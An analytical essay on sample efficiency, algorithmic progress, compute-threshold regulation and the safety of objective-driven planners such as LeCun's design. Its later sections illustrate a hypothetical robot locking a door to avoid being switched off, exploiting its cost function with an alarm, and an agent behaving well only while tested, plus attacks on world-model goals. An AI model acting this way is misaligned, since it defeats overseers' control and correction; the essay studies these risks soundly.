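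According to the report, training sets have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate they grow about tenfold in two and a half years, so a learner that needed a tenth as much data would postpone a data shortage by only about that long. Sample efficiency therefore has to improve by a very large factor, or keep improving, to change a long-range forecast much.

Developers also have other sources of data. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that reinforcement learning can already produce better training data than people do, and that models could produce more by thinking for longer. It concludes that running out of human data would slow a period of rapid self-improvement without ending it. For example, if successive steps of improvement would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and each now takes 50% longer, they take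 18, 9 and 4.5 months and still get shorter. This only follows if the steps were already getting shorter, which is the disputed part.

Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), doubts that models have become much more sample-efficient in training over the last few years. He thinks they improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data. If he is right, recent progress is no evidence that sample efficiency will rise, but any gains from such a rise would add to the existing trend. The effect would probably be largest in robotics, which has no equivalent of the internet's text.

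### How fast does training get cheaper?

Several groups have measured the rate of what they usually call algorithmic progress, the fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term a misnomer, because better data also reduce the computation needed. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) attributes a large share of the gains to data, though its author says he has no detailed evidence.

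The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. It used over 200 evaluations of how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, and estimated that the computation needed to reach a fixed score halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. The 90% confidence interval was 2 to 22 months, or 64-fold to 1.5-fold a year, so the familiar figure of "about three times a year" is imprecise. The method covers only text prediction, not tasks such as coding and mathematics, as MIT CSAIL noted in its account of the work.

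Two studies from December 2025 tried to measure broader abilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put models and benchmarks on a single scale. If models A and B were tested on one benchmark and models B and C on another, A could be compared with C through B's results. The study's estimates of efficiency gains were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

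*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), got much larger numbers. It looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included the training that follows pretraining. For each level of an index of abilities, it measured how fast the computation needed to reach that level fell, using only models that reached it with less computation than any earlier model. The median was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was 60-fold. For the following year, the author expected about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

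This measures how quickly others can catch up with a level already reached. Suppose a company uses 100 units of computation to reach a new level, when the best available methods would have needed 25. A year later, a competitor gets there with 5. The competitor used a twentieth of the first company's computation, but the best methods improved only fivefold. A commenter on the full version, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, argues that the result depends on models that used computation this inefficiently, namely Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the Rosetta Stone paper, still agrees that threefold is too low for catching up.

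None of these numbers measures sample efficiency, because all of them count computation. A common approximation for a language model is

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a 10-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² operations. If a better design let a 4-billion-parameter model perform as well after 2 trillion tokens, the total would fall to 4.8 × 10²². The studies would record a 20% saving, even though the new model needed twice as much data. By contrast, the Atari agent BBF used more computation to learn from less play.

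The causes of past gains also matter for predicting future ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that computation had become 22,000 times more effective between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time, which explained less than a factor of 10 of that gain. Their survey of other innovations explained less than another factor of 10. The two factors multiply to less than 100, so a factor of more than 220 remains unexplained.

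MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gains from better algorithms to innovations that save more computation at larger scales. A new design might halve the computation needed to train a small model and cut it by a factor of 20 for a huge one. Growth in computation may therefore have caused much of what looks like better algorithms. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this as weak evidence against extrapolating past algorithmic progress. It is also a reason not to assume that a small laboratory will benefit as much as a large company.

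### A human lifetime of computation

A person learns a great deal while using an amount of computation that can be roughly estimated. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person learns for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, the total is

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By this estimate, a machine with a person's learning efficiency could reach adult human ability with a tenth of that.

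The estimate of 10¹⁵ is very uncertain. One way to get such a figure is to multiply the number of connections in the brain (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) by the signals each receives per second (0.1 to 1) and the operations needed to imitate the effect of a signal (1 to 100). Joseph Carlsmith used this method, among others, in a 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He thought 10¹⁵ more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, but he didn't rule out a requirement many thousands of times higher. The inputs above already allow a range of 10,000:

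| Operations per second | Total over 10⁹ seconds | Compared with the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | a thousandth |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | a tenth |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | ten times |

The comparison could mislead even if 10¹⁵ were exactly right, because it counts only the computation used in one successful lifetime by a learner whose design evolution had already found. A developer would have to find the design first, and the *International AI Safety Report* says that research and development already account for most of AI companies' spending on computation. One lifetime also produces only one person's knowledge, which is much narrower than a language model's.

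The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ operations, or a hundred lifetimes by the central estimate, without producing a system that learns everything a person can. The total amount of computation is therefore a poor guide to ability unless the algorithm is known. The calculation supports the claim that efficient learning is physically possible, but not that anyone is close to achieving it.

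### What a computation threshold would miss

Regulators use training computation because developers can estimate it before training starts and because language models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. This pattern already has exceptions. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks, although OpenAI probably used less computation to train it.

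A fixed compute threshold also covers fewer dangerous systems as training becomes more efficient. If a harmful ability takes 10²⁵ operations to train today, a threefold improvement a year would let developers reach it with 10²⁴ in about 25 months. At MIRI's median estimate of 16-fold a year, it would take 10 months, and at 60-fold, less than 7. The relevant rate here is how fast the compute needed to match an existing ability falls, because regulators need to know when less well-funded developers will be able to copy it.

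The threshold also leaves out computation used after training, which matters for systems that search before they act. The European Commission's guidelines identify general-purpose models partly by whether they can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A robot planner that produces only embeddings and actions might therefore not count as one, however much computation went into it.

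Most small systems are harmless, though, and a compute threshold spares their developers much unnecessary work. DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft in nine days on one graphics processor. Its training took fewer than 10²¹ operations, less than one ten-thousandth of the EU threshold, and nobody has suggested that it is dangerous.

Existing rules include some alternatives to compute thresholds. The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its number of users, its autonomy and its "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks". The Commission can also change the threshold to reflect better algorithms or hardware. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserves its strictest duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Those duties would not apply to a small laboratory with an unusually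 efficient learner.

Testing what a model can do is a more direct alternative. The *International AI Safety Report* counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, describing how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. Capability tests work for any architecture, but someone has to know the system exists and decide to test it. This would be hardest for regulators when a project is obscure and needs little hardware.

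### Could a brain-like learner arrive suddenly?

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how a brain-like AI might work, thinks such a project is the most likely source of superintelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he writes that he doesn't expect language models ever to found and run a billion-dollar company without help. But people can do this kind of thing, and the genome that specifies their brains is small. He infers that a fairly simple, undiscovered learning algorithm is enough for general intelligence.

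Byrnes then argues that progress from an unimpressive version to a superhuman one would be quick. Language models became useful early because they imitate human text. A brain-like learner would have to work out most things for itself, as the program AlphaZero did when it learned games by playing against itself. Until the algorithm was nearly complete, language models would be better at anything it could do, so it would attract little attention or money. Byrnes can't think of an obstacle that would let such a system match people but stop it from surpassing them. He guesses that the final stretch would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two calendar years.

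He also expects the hardware needs to be tiny, and guesses that training would take a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022. His reference is GPT-4, which took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the estimate comes to 2 × 10²² operations, or one five-hundredth of the EU threshold. Ten of NVIDIA's H100 processors, each doing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would finish in a little over three weeks at full speed. Tens of thousands of groups could then train such a system, and monitoring large data centres would do little to stop them.

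Byrnes presents the hardware figure as a guess based on his opinions about what the brain computes, and he doesn't defend it in the essay. It implies that the brain does about 2 × 10¹³ useful operations a second, near the bottom of the range above. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* uses a higher estimate for a human lifetime, 3 × 10²³ operations, and says that much computation would cost about $200,000 in 2025 and $30,000 five years later. Even at those prices, many laboratories could afford to experiment at this scale, though the experiments might not succeed.

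In the most detailed reply posted under the essay, a commenter argues that weaker versions of the new algorithm would come first. Developers would run them inefficiently on huge clusters or combine them with language models, as in many current hybrids. The commenter expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. Evolution provides some support for this view. It works through small changes that are mostly useful in themselves, so parts of the brain's algorithm should be useful without the rest.

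Both sides cite the game of Go. During one training run, a version of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, went from roughly the level of the world's thousandth-best player to slightly above the best in about 25 hours. But Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. Those years include the search for the algorithm, whereas the 25 hours show only how fast it could improve once it was finished. Byrnes's argument holds only if most of that search happens before the system looks impressive. Go is also a poor guide to how long a system would take to learn in the real world, because a computer can play millions of games against itself without waiting for real-world events.

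Experiments are slower in most other fields. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that even in AI research, it can take a long time to find out whether a change to an algorithm has helped. A sample-efficient learner would need fewer experiments but couldn't shorten a drug trial or a growing season. Adoption can be slow too. Diagnostic systems that match doctors in research settings often need another three to five years before hospitals use them widely. But slow adoption is a weaker reply to Byrnes than slow experimentation, because he expects the dangerous system to appear before anyone deploys it.

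Byrnes responds to the claim that algorithms improve gradually in a note added to the essay in July 2026. He says that language models' long series of improvements is partly an illusion, and that the real improvements come from the models' dependence on data and computation. He develops this argument in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). The MIT results fit the claim about data and computation fairly well, but they don't show that a brain-like algorithm would behave differently.

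Byrnes's starting point looks somewhat weaker than it did in 2025, given how quickly GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games. Running a company for years is a much harder test than a grid game, so that result doesn't refute him. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) also questions how much of the human advantage requires a new algorithm to explain, because people bring years of earlier experience to a new task. Nobody has demonstrated the kind of algorithm Byrnes describes, and he estimates, without much confidence, that it will arrive in 5 to 25 years.

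### How forecasters treat a change of architecture

Byrnes complains that most people who work on AI safety will agree that the algorithms could change, but answer every other question as if they won't. Trend-based forecasts have that assumption built in. The *International AI Safety Report*, for example, extrapolates from the length of software tasks that AI agents complete 80% of the time, which had been doubling about every seven months. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time at about four months. Progress can evidently speed up without a replacement for language models, so a forecaster who expects faster progress only after a new architecture arrives could be badly wrong.

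The report also includes four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. These treat the ability to learn in use as one of the main differences between a slow future and a fast one:

| Scenario | Learning new skills in 2030 | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | No robust ability | Current methods reach their limits, with no major breakthrough |
| Progress slows | No robust ability, though systems keep useful memories | Current methods give only imperfect solutions |
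| Progress continues | Some learning on the job | Developers extend current methods or find new algorithms |
| Progress accelerates | Systems learn easily while in use | More scaling, major breakthroughs and help from AI with research |

The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible but gives no probabilities for them. Even the third scenario doesn't require a new architecture, because extending existing methods might be enough. DNA sequencing, the historical parallel for the fastest scenario, is the closest to a change of architecture. It improved faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020 because researchers found new ways to sequence DNA.

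The report gives probabilities from a pilot study on a related question. Forecasters were asked whether, in the next few years, as much AI progress as occurred from 2018 to 2024 could happen within two years. The median answer was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate predictions). These numbers don't separate the effect of a new kind of learner from other causes of acceleration, such as automated research.

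Ho and colleagues found that their method of putting benchmarks on a common scale can detect rapid accelerations. It might help forecasters notice a change soon after it happens, but only if new systems are tested on the same benchmarks as old ones. The data would probably not include a robot learner, or a brain-like system that its developers kept private.

### Testing a system that keeps learning

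A test before release measures what a system can do at that time. Byrnes points out that a system that keeps learning might fail to understand something during the test and work it out later. Suppose testers give a system 100 attempts at breaking into a computer network, and its success rate rises from 1% to 3%. After release, its copies might make a million attempts at related tasks. The test would show that the system was weak at the start, but not how far it would improve. The copies would also learn different things from different users, so one copy's test results might not apply to another.

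This argument is still mostly untested, because the weights of widely used language models normally stay fixed after release. But GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when the software preserved its earlier reasoning, which is direct evidence that memory can greatly change a test result. A safety test that gives a system poor memory could underestimate its abilities in the same way, even if the system never updates its weights.

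Evaluators could give a system a fixed amount of practice at a dangerous task and measure how much it improves. They could also repeat the tests after release, and developers could keep earlier versions to undo harmful changes. These measures would cost more than a single test, and improvement over 100 attempts may not predict improvement over a million. New learning might also damage a system's safety training, just as it can damage older skills. Developers could instead freeze the weights in sensitive uses, but they would lose much of the benefit of continual learning.

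Current rules are poorly suited to systems that learn efficiently. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. An efficient learner could acquire a new skill with a tiny fraction of that computation, so the company that trained it to do so might not take on those duties.

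### When scarce data no longer protects

Developers can try to keep dangerous information out of a model by removing it from the training data. Suppose 100,000 documents cover a hazardous technique and a filter removes 99% of them. A learner that needs 10,000 documents can't learn the technique from the 1,000 that remain, but one that needs only 100 can. To prevent that, the filter would have to remove more than 99.9%. Similarly, someone with only a small collection of material could teach the technique to a released model by retraining it, if the model learns efficiently enough.

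Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and others tested this kind of filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Their filtered language models withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. This is good evidence that filtering can protect today's models, but the protection depends on how inefficiently they learn from new text. The researchers also found that filtering didn't stop the models from using dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, and learning from a prompt is the most sample-efficient thing that language models do.

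Efficient learning would help defenders too, for example by letting them recognise new malware from one or two samples. Information also isn't the only obstacle to misuse, since making a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well. The *International AI Safety Report* says it is still difficult to assess how much the material barriers hold people back. A more efficient learner might need fewer failed experiments to give good advice, but somebody would still have to carry them out.

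## Would an AI that plans towards explicit objectives be easier to keep safe?

Fast learning would be less worrying if designers could reliably limit what a system does with its abilities, and LeCun thinks they could. His agent would choose every action by searching for the plan with the lowest cost, so designers could add costs, which he calls guardrails, for unwanted outcomes. His 2024 slides describe the aim as safety "by design, not by fine-tuning". In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he gave language models as his example of systems that rely on fine-tuning.

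In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun objects that fine-tuning can't cover everything, because there will always be unusual prompts that no training example resembles. He is talking about wrong answers, but a model that has learned from examples to refuse harmful requests could fail in the same way on an unfamiliar one. An agent with guardrails would instead check every plan before acting. LeCun also considers it a bad idea to act without predicting the consequences, and says it "might be dangerous" (Brown University, 2026).

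### How a guardrail changes a plan

In LeCun's Brown lecture, the task cost applies to the predicted final state, while the guardrail costs apply at each step on the way:

total cost = task cost(final state) + sum of guardrail costs(each predicted state)

Suppose a robot has to carry a kettle of boiling water across a kitchen where somebody is standing. The task cost is the trip time in seconds. At each predicted step that puts the robot less than 1 metre from the nearest person, the guardrail adds 20 points per metre of shortfall. The straight route includes three steps at 0.8, 0.3 and 0.8 metres from the person. The shortfalls total 1.1 metres, so the guardrail adds 22 points.

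| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight past the person | 10 | 22 | 32 |
| Go round the table | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Wait until the person leaves, then go straight | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The guardrail makes the robot go round the table instead of straight past the person, and the robot needs no training on examples of people near kettles.

The robot's choice depends on the weight, though. At 5 points per metre instead of 20, the straight route would total 15.5 points and the robot would take it. Designers could avoid this trade-off by making the guardrail a strict limit and discarding every plan that breaks it. The robot would then need a safe fallback, such as stopping, for when no plan passes.

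### Does a planner need a wish to dominate?

LeCun also rejects the idea that a very intelligent machine would want to take over. In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and Anthony Zador argued that AI has no survival instinct to make it dominate others, because it never had to evolve. Turing Post's *Tony Zador and Yann LeCun on possibility of AI enslaving the world* quotes their view that intelligence provides "merely the means" to achieve a goal. In the interview with Manyika, LeCun says "We will still be their boss" and expects people to direct AI systems that solve problems better than they do, much as a professor directs talented students.

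This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence produces ambition by itself. But a planner can resist control without any ambition. Suppose the kettle robot predicts a 30% chance that somebody will switch it off on its way round the table, and an unfinished task costs 100. The expected cost is

0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 16 = 41.2

If locking the kitchen door takes 5 seconds and keeps everyone away from the switch, that plan's total is only 21. The robot locks the door because this helps it deliver the kettle. This is an example of what AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that staying switched on, gaining resources and preventing changes to one's goals are useful for almost any goal. Stuart Russell's example is a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it is dead.

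Designers could add a guardrail against locking doors, or against interfering with the switch in any way. They would then have to define interference well enough that a machine searching through thousands of alternatives would not find a form of interference the definition misses.

### Who writes the cost?

In 2023, Steven Byrnes argued that LeCun's 2022 paper leaves this problem unsolved. For the intrinsic cost, the part that designers fix in advance, the paper suggests drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity. He says each gives the agent a reason to resist people who get in its way. Removing these drives isn't a full solution, because an agent may need curiosity to learn, and even an aim like designing a better solar cell creates similar incentives.

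The agent therefore also needs drives that make it care about people or accept their control. LeCun's paper briefly suggests some, such as a drive that responds to joy in nearby humans. Byrnes had to guess how that drive would work. In his version, people label video frames by how happy the humans in them seem, a network learns to predict the labels, and the designers freeze that network inside the intrinsic cost.

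The frozen network then has to judge situations unlike any that people labelled. Byrnes imagines people strapped to beds on heroin drips, looking very happy and thanking the machine for keeping the drug flowing. He doesn't predict this particular outcome, but offers it as one of countless cases where the score could depart from what the designers meant. An agent might also find that a strangely edited film of smiling people scores even higher than real people do.

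The trainable critic is a separate source of error. It learns from the agent's past, so it may badly misjudge a plan to do something new, such as building a technology that has never existed. A capable planner will tend to exploit both kinds of error, just as it exploits errors in a world model.

The same problem appears on a small scale if the kettle robot has a fourth option, sounding a deafening alarm so that the person jumps back. This takes 12 seconds and keeps the robot more than a metre away, so the total cost is 12, less than going round the table. It satisfies the guardrail, but the designers wanted the person to be safe and comfortable, and distance was only a measure of that. They can add a cost for noise, but a better planner with a better world model will find options they haven't thought of.

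Keeping plans close to familiar behaviour, as V-JEPA 2-AC's movement limit does, would rule out some of these tricks. Byrnes thinks some version of this may be promising, but that the obvious ones would stop an agent from learning new things or doing research.

He doesn't claim the problem is impossible. Most people have kind impulses as well as selfish ones, so some mechanism must produce them. He guesses that the brain's equivalent of an intrinsic cost would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode, but says nobody knows what those lines are. He thinks researchers should find out before they develop the rest of the design.

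LeCun treats such worries as engineering problems. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he expects guardrails to make future systems "safe by construction" and compares the risk with that of air travel, which careful design and regulation have made safe. The comparison is reasonable for a kettle robot, because designers can discover the alarm trick in a simulator and fix it. It is less reassuring for a system that, unlike an aircraft, can search for gaps in its own safety rules and invent strategies its testers haven't imagined. Fixing problems gradually also depends on seeing failures while they are still small, which sudden progress could prevent.

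### Leventov's repairs

Roman Leventov replied to Byrnes in 2023 that a modified version of LeCun's design might work. He proposed adding an "altruism controller" that records how much of each plan's appeal comes from helping people and how much from things like saving power or gaining resources. Saving power is a normal reason for choosing how to move an arm, but if it became the main reason for a plan covering a day among people, the module would make the agent reconsider the plan at a higher level or adjust its other modules.

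Leventov also wanted the critic to include networks that judge whether a plan meets human standards in ethics, science and reasoning. He thought the upper levels of the world model should change very slowly, perhaps hardly at all over five years, so that people and their inspection tools could keep up. He admitted that the controller might fail or that the agent might tamper with it, but he said that other practical approaches had no guarantees either, and that even a perfectly obedient robot could be dangerous in the wrong hands.

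Byrnes answered that he couldn't see what code anyone would write. Leventov had said the biggest problem might be that people disagree about ethics and reasoning, but Byrnes said that even if only one person's opinions counted, he would have no idea how to turn her standards into a program.

Byrnes is right that most of the proposal restates the problem without solving it. A network that judges ethics has to generalise to unfamiliar plans just as a network that judges happiness does. The altruism controller is more specific and could catch some bad plans, but it relies on the same scores to measure how much a plan helps people, so the heroin plan would seem to be driven almost entirely by kindness.

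### When the model misses the danger

Even a perfectly written guardrail can only penalise dangers that the world model predicts. Suppose a child is sitting on the floor behind the table, where the robot's camera can't see. The model predicts an empty floor, so going round the table still has a predicted guardrail cost of 0, and the robot takes that route to avoid the adult it can see. It then passes 0.2 metres from the child for three steps. The true guardrail cost is 3 × 0.8 × 20 = 48, which brings the true total to 64, twice the cost of the straight route.

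*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of 163 works, gives a similar example of a robot that loses track of a hidden obstacle. The survey notes that a planner can report no violations and still be unsafe, because its model may leave out the relevant event.

Model exploitation can also turn a small error rate into a large risk. Suppose the planner considers 1,000 fast plans, all of which would bring the kettle too close to someone, and the model misses 1% of violations at random. About ten of these plans will look fast and harmless, so the planner will choose one of them over a slower plan that is safe. Real errors aren't independent, since a model tends to make the same mistake about similar plans, but a guardrail that works on 99% of plans could still let the planner choose an unsafe one most of the time.

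*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) reports this kind of selection in DINO-WM, though without guardrails. On a task with a wall and a door, the planner's final plan failed in 52% of the problems where the same search had earlier produced a plan that worked.

### Restricting planners

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and others conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They define a long-term planning agent as one designed to prefer one plan over another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long period. LeCun's complete design would fit this definition.

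They worry most about an agent that learns from rewards and could get more of them by taking control from the people who provide them. They argue that safety tests can't show whether such an agent is safe. An agent that recognises a test has a reason to behave well until it is over, and a test that it can't tell from real life would give it a real opportunity to do harm. They therefore want strict controls on the resources needed to build such agents.

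The strongest objection is that a regulator would have to recognise a dangerous planner before anyone built it. Resources such as computing power would be a poor guide if learning became much more efficient. The definition is also hard to apply to language models, which can now produce plans of over a thousand steps although developers didn't design them mainly as planners. A rule broad enough to catch systems that plan in other ways could also stop a lot of useful work.

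### Removing the goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes a "Scientist AI" that has a world model but no goals. One part of it generates theories that could explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts express uncertainty, so the system can give weight to several explanations at once.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that building honesty into an AI would be enough to make it safe. Wiblin, who conducted the interview, compares the system in his summary to a weather model, which predicts the weather without preferring any outcome. In the near term, it could act as a guardrail for other agents. For example, if it estimated a 3% chance that someone was behind the kitchen table and a 50% chance that a person there would be burned, it would put the risk of that route at 1.5%. With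 a limit of 0.1%, it would block the plan even though there was probably no one there.

In July, LawZero, a non-profit organisation, announced a mathematical version of the argument in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Bengio led the team behind the paper itself, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which argues separately for the predictor's accuracy and its safety, and derives a bound on the risk. One of its conditions is "consequence-invariance", roughly that training should give the predictor no reason to prefer one effect of its answers over another. Without such a condition, a system rewarded for accurate forecasts might learn to make them come true. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can cause customers to withdraw their money, which can make it fail.

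The strongest objection is that a good predictor can easily be turned into an agent. A user can ask which action is most likely to achieve a goal, take that action and ask again. The combined system then has a goal, even though the predictor has none. LawZero's long-term plans include using Scientist AI as an agent, so it still has to address what goals such an agent should have. Its approach could still help, because a guardrail needs honest estimates of harm. But those estimates have to be accurate for very rare events, and the predictor's concept of harm has to match what people mean by it.

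Cost is another obstacle. The system could reuse much of current AI technology, with a different training objective and data format, but according to Wiblin's summary, training it from scratch at full scale would be expensive. LawZero has raised about $35 million.

### Asking for proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and others, calls for more than a prediction that an AI's plan will score well on its objectives. The proposal has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. The proof could be absolute or put an upper limit on the probability of harm.

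The world model here could be a deliberately cautious one instead of the one the agent learned for itself. In the kitchen, it would assume that a person might be anywhere the camera can't see. The verifier would then reject the route round the table, and the robot would have to wait 40 seconds or get a better view. The proof would protect the child, but the robot would also be slower on days when nobody was there.

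The strongest objection is that a proof about a model applies to the real world only to the extent that the model is accurate. For a robot that must keep its distance, engineers can measure speeds and stopping distances and probably describe the risk well enough. For a system that gives medical advice or designs new chemicals, no existing model predicts the responses of people, bodies and institutions accurately enough to support such a proof. Byrnes's problem also arises again when writing the specification, since the verifier would approve the alarm if the specification mentioned only distance.

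Bengio is an author of all three proposals, which can be combined. A law could forbid the most capable planners unless they had a safety proof, and an honest predictor could help people build the world model that the proof depends on.

### Can people read the plans?

LeCun's design has one clear advantage for inspection. Engineers can record every plan the agent considered, the states it predicted and how much each cost contributed. If the robot goes round the table, they can see that it rejected the straight route because guardrail costs added 22 points. They could also add a child to the predicted state and see whether the plan changes. Byrnes, who is otherwise very critical, thinks it is useful to know which part of a system is the world model and which is the critic, even if the numbers inside each are unreadable. A commenter replied that the labels could be misleading, because the actor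 and critic may learn to predict and plan for themselves.

The predicted states are hard to interpret. None of the 192 numbers in a LeWorldModel embedding is labeled "child", for example, and the probes described earlier could read positions from them but not speed. Researchers can also probe only for what they think to look for. Wang and colleagues say that latent models aren't impossible to inspect, but that nobody has directly validated how their numbers correspond to a given physical hazard. They add that a feature irrelevant to the reward may still matter for safety, so an encoder could do well on its task while discarding information about a danger.

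A decoder can turn a predicted state into a picture, but the picture may look fine even when the plan is bad. Tian and colleagues examined the predicted final states of plans that failed. On the wall task, all but one were as close to the training data as real frames, and on a task with a robot arm and a cube, 95% were. Someone looking at such a prediction would see an ordinary scene in which the plan had worked. The predicted cost distinguished failed plans from successful ones no better than guessing on the wall task, and barely better on the cube task.

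They had more success with a check on the actions. A small network estimates the total movement needed to get from one predicted state to the next. If the movement in the plan is very different, the planner adds a penalty. On the wall task, this raised the success rate from 39% to 76% without retraining the world model. But it didn't help planners that already rarely lost good plans, and it wouldn't reveal the child behind the table, since the robot's movements would match the prediction.

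Language models have a different advantage because many of them write out their reasoning in words. Tomek Korbak and others, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), argue that this gives people a chance to notice an intention to misbehave before a model acts on it. They call this chance fragile because a model may leave important reasons out of its written reasoning, and further training could make the text less informative. They also warn that models that reason in latent space might not need to write anything down, which would leave people no reasoning to read.

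In the interview with Manyika, LeCun says that search should happen in an abstract space of continuous numbers instead of in language. His agents would therefore produce a reliable record of costs attached to states that people can't yet read, instead of a readable but sometimes unreliable account of their reasoning. The record is probably more useful for a robot arm with a few simple guardrails, but an inspector would learn very little from a cost of 16 if the system were planning something as complicated as a company's strategy.

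### Few safety experiments

Researchers have run few safety experiments on agents with world models, and several of the recent ones test attacks. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) altered the image that sets LeWorldModel's goal. The changes were too small for a person to notice, but success on Push-T fell from 87% to 32%. The attack also worked in the other three environments released with the model. Planning towards an explicit goal is particularly vulnerable in this way, because anyone who can tamper with the goal can change what the agent tries to do. In May, *WMAttack* (2026) introduced an automated search for the most damaging attacks on such agents, saying that the field still lacked a dedicated tool for this.

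SafeDreamer, an agent from 2024, comes closer to testing LeCun's guardrails because it includes a safety cost in its imagined experience. Wang and colleagues note that its results depend on an oracle, an outside source that identifies harmful events. Here, that source is the simulator. The experiment can show whether an agent learns to avoid a known cost, but not how to write a cost that captures what people mean by harm, which Byrnes considers an unsolved problem.

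World models can also help with monitoring. If the robot predicts an empty floor and then sees a foot, the mismatch can trigger a stop. Wang and colleagues cite controlled experiments, some on physical machines, in which such mismatches revealed that something was wrong. Those experiments didn't show that a machine could recover in time.

The survey recommends giving the same set of plans to the learned model and to an independent, accurate simulator, then counting the plans that are safe according to the model but not the simulator. This count would directly measure the problem of the hidden child. Even with no violations in 300 independent trials, the true rate could still be about 1%. Wang and colleagues found no evaluation that followed a hazard from the model's internal state, through its choice of plan, to physical harm and a timely intervention. None of the experiments above tests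 whether a more capable planner with a good reason to get round a guardrail would find a workaround like the alarm.
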